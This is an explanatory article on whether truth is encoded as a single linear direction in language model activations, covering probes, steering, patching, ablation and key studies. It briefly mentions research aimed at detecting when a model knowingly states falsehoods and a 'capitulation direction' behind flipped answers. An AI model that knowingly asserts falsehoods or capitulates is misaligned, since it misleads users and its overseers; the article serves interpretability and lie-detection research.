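# Is truth a single direction in a language model's activations?

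## What it means for truth to lie along a direction

A truth direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. When a model processes "The city of Paris is in France", it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that differ in a regular way from those it computes for "The city of Paris is in Australia". A linear rule can often separate the two. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how much of a model's handling of truth a single direction accounts for. Part of the topic's appeal is practical. In *Truth is Universal*, for instance, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) want to detect when a model knowingly outputs something false.

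### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. The models in these studies are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and updates it at every layer. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then makes two additions. Leaving out some technical steps, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, write them like this, for the token at position i:

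x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP step, a small neural network, works on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so an experimenter can also add a vector at any layer and let the remaining layers work on the sum, as many experiments on truth do.

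An activation vector is the content of the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), this vector has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 such points, and researchers have to choose which to study. Most take the final token, usually the full stop. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole sentence.

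The choice of token matters. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried the last word of the statement instead of the full stop, and sometimes found that the activations varied mainly with the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether or not they were true. Researchers also have to choose a layer. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, while Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

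Pretraining teaches a model to continue text and produces a base model. An instruction-tuned model, or chat model, is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. A researcher can tell an instruction-tuned model to reply "Yes" or "No" to a statement, as Yu and colleagues do. A prompt that the model only has to continue needs no instruction. For example, Marks and Tegmark put two labelled examples before the statement, end the prompt with "This statement is:", and compare the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next word. The internal structure may not depend much on the extra training, since Bürger and colleagues found the same arrangement of true and false statements in the base version of LLaMA3-8B as in the instruction-tuned one.

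### Projections, probes and AUROC

An activation's projection onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. If the direction has length one, the projection is the dot product, which we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a toy two-dimensional space with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the activation (−1, 0.5) has a projection of −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction doesn't affect the projection.

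A linear probe is a classifier that uses this score and nothing else. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation μ of their training statements from each activation h, and then compute

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting w is, by their definition, the truth direction at that layer. There are other ways to get a w. The simplest subtracts the mean activation of false statements from the mean activation of true ones, which gives the difference-in-means direction.

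The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Say two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the direction separates the statements almost perfectly, but with the false ones scoring higher. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 and still misclassify many statements if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

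### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than the work on truth. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen", which suggested a male-to-female direction shared by many word pairs. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularized the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

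The hypothesis has a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found features that lie on a circle, including days of the week. When they moved a model's hidden state around the circle, the output changed as predicted. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be classed as one of the features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. Evidence about gender or sentiment therefore lends little support to a claim about truth, which needs its own experiments.

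For truth, the hypothesis is roughly that at a given layer of a given model there is a vector t such that true statements lie further along t than false ones, whatever their topic or wording. Most of the dispute is about whether a single vector works across topics and wordings, since it is easy to find one that separates true from false sentences in a single list about cities.

A linear representation can have more than one dimension, though people often treat "linear" and "one-dimensional" as the same. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah admits that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* confused the two. He now calls a representation linear if its features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling, which features with two or more dimensions can also do. Truth could therefore occupy a plane without refuting the linear hypothesis. Olah adds that someone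 who probes for one fixed property will find a direction for it even when the underlying feature has several dimensions, because each point on the feature defines its own ray. So a successful probe is weak evidence that truth has only one dimension.

### Three claims about one direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers used "linear representation" in at least three ways. Some meant that the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen", all lie in one shared subspace. Others meant that a linear probe can measure the concept, and others that adding a vector can change the concept without changing other concepts. The question of whether one direction suffices for truth is similarly ambiguous, because "suffices" can mean three things.

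The claim that truth lies along a direction can mean that one direction is enough to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose an experimenter projects a model's activations for a thousand statements about cities onto a vector w, and nearly every true statement scores above zero and nearly every false one below. The experimenter can then use w to tell true from false, at least for statements about cities. This doesn't show that the model itself uses w, since changing the activations along w might not affect its output.

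It can also mean that one direction is enough to change the model's answer. For example, a capable model replies FALSE to the statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" ("silla" means chair). The experimenter then runs the model again while adding a multiple of some vector v to the residual stream. If the reply changes to TRUE, and the same v does this for other false statements, then v is enough to change the answer.

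The third meaning is that v is the only direction that does this. If adding a second vector, at right angles to v, turned FALSE into TRUE just as reliably, v would still work but would not be unique. The right angle matters because a vector ten degrees away from v has about 98 per cent of its length along v and will naturally have much the same effect, so finding one is not evidence against uniqueness. The same question arises for reading, where a second perpendicular direction might sort true from false as well as the first. Uniqueness is the hardest of these claims to establish, because one good counterexample disproves it, while failing to find one, even after many searches, doesn't prove it.

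There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish reading activations from changing them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a vector added to activations and a vector used to score them are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as the same sort of list. Suppose the activations are described in new units, so that every first coordinate doubles. An added vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe of (1, 1) has to become (½, 1) to give every activation the same score as before. The two vectors, which began as identical lists, now point in different directions. Calling a reading direction and a steering direction "the same" therefore requires choosing a geometry.

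Park and colleagues proved that the vector for reading a concept and the vector for changing it coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, which they call the causal inner product. Their proof concerns the last layer, where the model turns its vector directly into word probabilities. Most truth directions come from the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending the result to those layers. For now, we have to find out by experiment whether the vector used to read truth is also the one that changes the answer. Later sections test the three claims separately.

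### What counts as truth

The studies use "truth" in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark use it to mean the truth or falsehood of a factual statement, and they consider only statements that are simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Their appendix distinguishes truth in this sense from correct question answering, honesty and compliance. "What country is Paris in? France" contains a correct answer, but they do not assign the exchange a truth value. "I like that plan" can be a lie without any error about the world. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and places Paris in Egypt has followed the instruction by producing a false sentence.

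They acknowledge that using only statements this plain has a drawback. The true statements are also the ones that most people believe, and that educated people believe, so a direction that tracked common belief would pass every test that a truth direction passes.

Other groups change the definition slightly. Yu and colleagues also use plain statements, but their training signal is the model's own "Yes" or "No", which is reasonable as long as the model nearly always answers correctly. Poulis and colleagues include statements that require some reasoning, such as sums with two or three operations. All of them study whether a sentence the model reads is true. Other research looks for directions that track whether the model's own output is correct. A direction could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

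### The shared datasets

Much of the work draws on the same few collections of sentences, most of which Marks and Tegmark built from fixed templates.

| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. (true) |
| Spanish–English translations | 354 | The Spanish word "uno" means "one". (true) |
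| negated translations | 354 | The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". (true) |
| larger than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| smaller than | 1,980 | Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two. (true) |

Each city appears once with its real country and once with a wrong one. The wrong countries appear about as often as they do in the true statements. Otherwise, a probe could score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and removed words with more than one good translation. The number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

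The negated datasets are the most useful because they separate truth from likelihood. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so a supposed truth direction might only track how probable a sentence is. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement is 0.85, and for translations it is 0.95, so the two are hard to separate. When the statements are negated, the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the model rates France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also added a control set of text with no factual content that ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

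Later studies build on these sets. Bürger and colleagues add statements about chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and general science. They also include a negated version of each statement and join statements with "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues turn the city facts into counting problems, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

### Four positions

Marks and Tegmark defend the simplest view, that in large enough models one direction represents the truth of factual statements across topics and sentence forms. Bürger and colleagues argue for a plane, with one direction that points from false to true for every statement and a second that reverses when the statement contains a negation. Yu and colleagues propose a cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of several mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which is supposed to steer the model's answer.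 Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that there are many truth directions, ranging from those that work for a narrow kind of statement to those that work for many kinds.

These views only partly conflict. The plane mainly describes how to read truth from a model's activations, while the cone describes how to change its answers. A model could quite possibly have one direction that can be used to read truth well across many topics and five perpendicular directions that can each be used to flip its answers.

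## How a truth direction is computed and tested

Each of these positions depends on vectors that researchers compute from statements labelled true or false, then test by using them to change a model's activations while it runs. Two standard methods can produce different vectors from the same activations, and the vector that better separates true statements from false ones can have less effect on the model's answers.

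### Difference in means and its correction

Take a set of labelled statements and record one activation for each. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the average of the false ones. The difference-in-means direction is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A truth direction can be computed without training by subtracting the model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. Any property that is equally common among the true and the false statements cancels out. In the statements about cities, for example, the country roughly cancels out.

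The subtraction ignores how widely the activations scatter around their averages. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes the scatter into account. Subtract μ⁺ from every true activation and μ⁻ from every false one, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of what remains. The corrected direction is

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which statements with the same label vary more. Marks and Tegmark use this correction when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. They use δ alone when the topic changes, because the variation among statements about cities may be a poor guide to the variation among translations.

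Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, is closely related. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ if data is unlimited and the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. Real datasets are limited, and some, like the translations, have far fewer statements than an activation has coordinates. In that case, at least one flat boundary nearly always separates true from false perfectly, and usually many do. Logistic regression then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side.

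The same shortage of data affects the corrected direction, because a covariance matrix estimated from so few statements has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, get around this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

A small λ keeps most of the correction. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction of w(λ) approaches that of δ. The formula therefore gives a continuous range of candidate directions, with the difference in means, δ, at one end.

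### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth contributes +1 or −1 along (1, 0). An unrelated feature f, perhaps how formal the sentence is, contributes along (0.6, 0.8). It averages zero for true and false statements alike, with a standard deviation of 5. There is also a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. An activation is then

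x = t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8) + noise,

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Since f averages zero in both groups, μ⁺ is (1, 0), μ⁻ is (−1, 0), and δ is (2, 0). The difference in means recovers the direction of truth exactly.

The direction (1, 0) makes a poor classifier, though. Without noise, a true statement with f = −3 has the activation (1, 0) − 3(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, −2.4). Its projection onto (1, 0) is −0.8, so it is classified as false. This happens because the unrelated feature is not perpendicular to (1, 0), and its large variation obscures the difference between +1 and −1.

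A better classifier scores activations along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so f has no effect on the score. The true statement that looked false now scores 0.8 × (−0.8) + (−0.6) × (−2.4) = 0.8, so it is classified correctly. With these numbers, Fisher's formula Σ⁻¹δ gives nearly the same direction, (0.80, −0.59). If f follows a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.68 for (1, 0) and 0.99 for (0.8, −0.6).

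So the best classifier points 37 degrees away from the direction along which truth actually moves the activations. We can also write it as

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25(1, 0) − 0.75(0.6, 0.8).

Adding this vector to an activation raises t but also lowers f. If f is formality, the experimenter has made the statement both "truer" and less formal. A classifier can work well because part of its vector cancels out something irrelevant, but that part shouldn't be in a vector meant to represent truth.

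Sadeghi and Becker describe the difference using a result from brain imaging, where a filter extracts a signal from measurements and a pattern shows how the signal appears in them. Here, the filter is Σ⁻¹δ and the pattern is δ. Multiplying the filter by the overall covariance of the activations gives a multiple of the pattern. In the example, this turns (0.8, −0.6) back into (1, 0).

### Which vector is closer to the model's own?

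The example doesn't settle which vector is better for changing a real model's answer, because that depends on how later layers extract truth from the activations, which nobody knows in advance. A well-trained model might use the filter (0.8, −0.6). A step of length one along the filter would then move the model's reading by 1, while the same step along (1, 0) would move it by only 0.8.

The research group EleutherAI proved that δ is the safest choice when later layers score activations with an unknown vector β. The proof assumes only that a score based on β predicts the labels better than a constant guess. The average score must then be higher for true statements than for false ones, so β · δ is positive and adding δ always raises the score. For any vector that points in a different direction from δ, there is some β that satisfies the assumption but whose score falls when that vector is added.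 In the example, the dot product of β = (0.1, 1) is 0.2 with δ but −0.52 with the best classifier.

The guarantee holds even if the model tracks something close to truth, such as common belief, as long as the assumption still holds for the experimenter's labels. But it covers only the sign of the effect, so the effect could be tiny. It also treats the rest of the model as a single linear score, although the remaining layers are nonlinear.

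Early evidence favoured the difference in means. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B along a candidate truth direction, tuning the strength separately for each kind of direction. They tested the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5 per cent to 34.8 with the weights of a trained probe, and to 42.3 with the difference in means. But the difference in means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so some of its advantage may have come from a stronger shift.

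Sadeghi and Becker removed that complication by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed neutral sentences equally. In three instruction-tuned models, the best directions for reading had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and sentiment, against 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. On truthfulness, the best reading direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as δ did, which is good evidence that the best direction for reading can be weak for intervening. On sentiment, however, the best reading direction steered about as well as δ.

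Regression probes can fail more completely. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's birth year. Along each principal direction of the activations (the perpendicular axes of their scatter), such a probe has the weight

covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction in which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. In Llama-2-7B, intervening along the unpenalized probe's direction for birth year had no more effect than doing nothing. With a suitable penalty, the intervention cut the error by about half. In a small transformer, the unpenalized probe even predicted better on new sequences and still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues note that most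 probes use logistic regression, which their theory doesn't cover, so this is a warning for research on truth rather than a finding about it.

The choice between logistic regression and the difference in means sometimes has little effect on the direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods' directions for compassion had a cosine similarity of 0.98 or 0.99 (1 means identical). For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

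### Activation patching

Before computing a direction, a researcher has to decide which token and layer to take activations from. Activation patching can narrow this down. Marks and Tegmark used two prompts that differ in one word. After two labelled examples, one prompt ends "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and the other has "Chicago" instead of "Toronto". The procedure is as follows:

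1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer replace the vector with the saved one from the same position.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.
4. Repeat this for every token and every layer.

If a replacement makes TRUE much more likely, the vector at that position contains information that affects the answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of such positions.

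One group of vectors is at the word that varies, and these probably represent the city itself. Replacing one makes later layers process the statement as if it named Toronto instead of Chicago, so the model evaluates a true statement.

Another group of activations is at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Marks and Tegmark converted these vectors directly into word scores, and "true", "True" and "TRUE" scored highest, so the vectors already encode the model's answer.

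Marks and Tegmark were most interested in the group in between, over the last word of the statement and the full stop. Both prompts have the same text there, so a difference between the two vectors must come from earlier in the sentence. They suggest that these vectors store whether the statement is true. For their later experiments, they took activations from layer 15 because it was the last layer at which this group still mattered.

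Other research suggests that models gather information at punctuation. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction for positive and negative sentiment. Removing it everywhere reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76 per cent, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36 per cent. But Marks and Tegmark saw that in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they tested, information collected at the full stop for statements about cities but not for translations. A probe that uses only the activations at the full stop could therefore miss information in that model.

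Patching can't identify a truth direction, because it replaces the whole vector. The vectors at the full stops after "Toronto is in Canada" and "Chicago is in Canada" may differ in thousands of coordinates, and some of those differences may represent which city was mentioned. The output can also be misleading. Replacing a vector in the group over the city's name also produces TRUE, although that vector probably represents the city's name and not whether the statement is true.

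Which run supplies the vector also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two tests. Moving a vector from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it tests whether the vector is enough to restore the behaviour. Moving a vector the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on the vector being replaced. The results can differ. For instance, if two tokens carry copies of the same information, either copy may be enough, in which case neither is necessary. The Toronto experiment is a test of the first kind, with TRUE as the desired answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can also lead to different conclusions.

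A variant called directional patching comes closer to testing a single direction. Given a vector v of length one, it replaces only the component along v:

x′ = x + (v · x_source − v · x)v.

Directional patching replaces an activation's component along v with the component from another run and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Because the inserted component occurred in another run, the method is less likely to create values along v that the model never produces. Tigges and colleagues used it on the model Pythia-1.4B with simple film reviews. Their measure of the shift in the output was 73.9 per cent for the difference in means, 71.1 per cent for logistic regression and 0.4 per cent for a random direction. On real reviews, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the difference in means, at 30.8 per cent compared with 27.5 per cent.

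### Activation addition and the normalized indirect effect

Activation addition doesn't need a second run. It adds a multiple of a vector r to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αr.

Yu and colleagues do this at one layer and at every token. Marks and Tegmark do it only at the tokens around the end of the statement. They add the vector to make the model treat a false statement as true, and subtract it to do the reverse.

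The number α sets the strength of the addition, and comparisons between vectors depend heavily on it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the same α had very different effects with different probes, so its experiments use a separate α for each combination of probe, model, dataset and layer. Marks and Tegmark choose α so that adding the vector to the average activation for false statements gives it the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. For the difference in means, the added vector is then δ itself.

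Under this rule, the vector added for any other probe has the length of δ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and δ. In the two-dimensional example, that gives a step of length 1.6 along (0.8, −0.6), against 2 along (1, 0). A logistic regression probe therefore gets a shorter step whenever its direction differs from δ. Marks and Tegmark find that the difference in means changes answers more, but part of the gap may come from the length of the step. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal disturbance is stronger evidence about which direction has more effect.

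To measure the effect, Marks and Tegmark compute the probability difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for each statement. Let PD⁺ be its average over true statements and PD⁻ its average over false ones, both without any intervention. Let PD⁻* be the average over false statements after adding the vector. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

Suppose the average is −0.5 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and adding the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.4. The effect is (0.4 + 0.5) / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.75, so the intervention closed three quarters of the gap. The opposite experiment subtracts the vector from true statements, and its effect is (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺). A value above 1 means the altered statements got more extreme answers than unaltered statements of the other kind. The values Marks and Tegmark measured vary widely with the training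 statements and model size.

A high value means that adding the vector is enough to change the answer on these prompts. The value is an average, so 0.5 could mean that every answer moved halfway or that half of the answers flipped completely. A vector that made the word TRUE more likely for any statement could also score well when added to false statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compares the effect on the probability of correct words with the effect on random words, which reveals vectors that only disturb the output in general.

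Nor does a successful addition show that the vector is unique, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) acknowledges about its own steering experiment.

### Directional ablation and the problem with zero

Directional ablation tests whether the model needs a direction. If r̂ is a vector of length one, the operation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x)r̂,

which removes the component along r̂ and leaves the rest alone. Yu and colleagues apply it at every token and every layer, both after the attention step and after the MLP step. Later layers then cannot write the component back, as they could if the experimenter removed it only once.

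They measure the result with the answer switching rate:

answers that become untruthful after ablation ÷ answers that were truthful before.

Even a rate of 100 per cent doesn't show that ablation has removed the model's only information about whether the statement is true, because ablation sets the component to zero, and zero may be far from neutral.

Suppose true statements average +8 along r̂, false statements average +2, and later layers classify anything above +5 as true. Ablation sets every statement's component along r̂ to 0. This is below the +5 boundary, and even below the average for false statements, so later layers classify every statement as false.

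| Intervention on the component along r̂ | True statements | False statements | How later layers read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8 | +2 | true and false |
| Subtract 6 from true, add 6 to false | +2 | +8 | false and true |
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 0 | both false |
| Replace by the mean | +5 | +5 | on the boundary |

In this example, the model answers "No" to every true statement after ablation, so the switching rate on true statements is 100 per cent. The ablation erased the difference between the groups, but it also shifted the true statements by −8, which is more than the −6 needed to turn an average true statement into an average false one. The same switch could occur even if the model had a second source of information about truth, as long as that source was too weak to outweigh the shift.

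Ablation can also make a direction look irrelevant when the model relies on it completely. Suppose true statements average −2, false ones −8, and the boundary is at −5. The groups are as far apart as before, but zero now counts as true, so every true statement still gets the answer "Yes" after ablation. Testing only true statements would therefore miss the model's reliance on the direction. Ablating the false statements too would reveal it, because their answers would all change to "Yes".

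A less biased version replaces the component with its average:

x′ = x − (r̂ · (x − μ))r̂,

where μ is the mean activation over a balanced set of true and false statements. In the first example this puts every statement at +5. The component no longer favours either answer, so whatever the model still knows from elsewhere can decide. If it continues to answer correctly, it has another source of information. If its answers fall to chance, it probably depended on this direction, at least for these statements.

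*LEACE* (2023) supports the use of averages by proving that, under the usual measures of loss, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean. Both kinds of ablation make the class means equal if r̂ points along δ, but ablation to zero usually also moves the overall mean. The *LEACE* method preserves the overall mean and changes the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain ablation along δ is equivalent to the *LEACE* method if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. A language model's residual stream isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

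For two classes, the method amounts to using the filter w = Σ⁻¹δ to decide how much to remove, and then removing it along δ:

x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)]δ.

In the two-dimensional example, the true statement at (−0.8, −2.4) scores 0.8 on the filter, and δ = (2, 0) scores 1.6. The method therefore subtracts half of δ, which leaves (−1.8, −2.4), or −3(0.6, 0.8). This removes truth and leaves the unrelated feature intact. Plain ablation along (1, 0) would have left (0, −2.4), damaging the unrelated feature too.

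Replacing a component with its mean also has weaknesses. If true statements cluster tightly around +8 and false ones around +2, hardly any statement has a component near the mean of +5, so the model may respond to that value unpredictably. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages. One alternative is to use the value from another input. Another is to search for the constant that harms the model's performance least, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls optimal ablation. Getting the same result with several of these methods is much stronger evidence than getting it with zero alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also warns that equal means for true and false statements may not carry over from the statements used to compute them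 to new data, and that a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance when their means are equal.

### The controls a good test needs

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's output, so the most basic control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer. In the TruthfulQA experiment by Li and colleagues, a random direction raised the score only from 30.5 to 31.2 per cent, even at the strength that worked best for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe identified cases in which an error propagated through a model's written reasoning, but adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random ones.

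Random vectors are a fairly weak baseline because, in thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to any direction of interest. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, the direction from a probe trained with the same procedure and activations but with shuffled labels. A real truth direction should clearly outperform the shuffled-label direction.

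Even a direction that separates two classes significantly better than chance needs a causal test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that ablating a direction with a separation score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, changed nothing. Ablating another, with a score of 0.710, also had no effect. Only ablating a direction that scored 0.778 changed behaviour, reducing the share of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points.

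A test should also use topics that weren't used to find the direction. If a vector computed from statements about cities changes answers about other cities, it may only represent whether a city and a country are associated. Marks and Tegmark compute vectors from statements about cities or number comparisons and use them to intervene on statements about Spanish translations, which rules out most explanations that are specific to one topic. The test should include negated statements too, because they separate truth from likelihood.

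Finally, the intervention should not change unrelated behaviour, since damaging a model badly enough will also change its answers about cities. Yu and colleagues therefore compare the model's output with and without ablation on 200 ordinary instructions, such as requests to summarize or rewrite a text. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and reject any cone containing a vector that scores above 0.1. The mean divergence was between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models for which they report it. Low values on such prompts rule out general damage, but they don't show that the vector affects only truth. It could also change how confidently the model answers or how readily it agrees, which requests to summarize a text would hardly reveal.

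## The case for one general direction

If a model has a general truth direction, a vector computed from statements about one topic should also distinguish true from false statements about another. Early probes seemed to carry over between topics, but some failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B gave the idea new support, and a later model of the training process suggests why a language model might learn such a direction.

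### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activation for each version.
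2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimizing the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors making one of the probabilities small. The procedure doesn't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true", so the researchers have to settle that afterwards.

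On ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, which lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but didn't lower the accuracy of the method's probe. The method's probes also worked on tasks unrelated to the ones they were trained on, so Burns and colleagues suggested that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task.

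The method's weakness is that many features other than truth could take opposite values in the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" is not necessarily knowledge.

Probes trained with labels had problems too. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on statements about five topics, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on a sixth, with fairly good results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the original science statements and 550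 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

An accuracy of 37 per cent is well below chance, so the probes had found something that tends to reverse when a statement contains "not". Bürger and colleagues later traced this to a second direction. The probes' boundaries could be curved, so their failure isn't evidence against linear probes in particular.

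### Truth in the principal components of LLaMA-2-13B

Marks and Tegmark suspected that confusing or ambiguous statements in earlier datasets caused part of the trouble. They began with principal component analysis, which doesn't use labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They put no examples or instructions before the statements, so they weren't asking the model to judge whether the statements were true.

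In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the first two principal components of each simple dataset, so truth is among the largest sources of variation in those activations. This is partly because Marks and Tegmark built the datasets to vary little in other ways. More impressively, the first principal component of the statements about cities also separated true from false in other datasets, including some that other researchers had written for different purposes.

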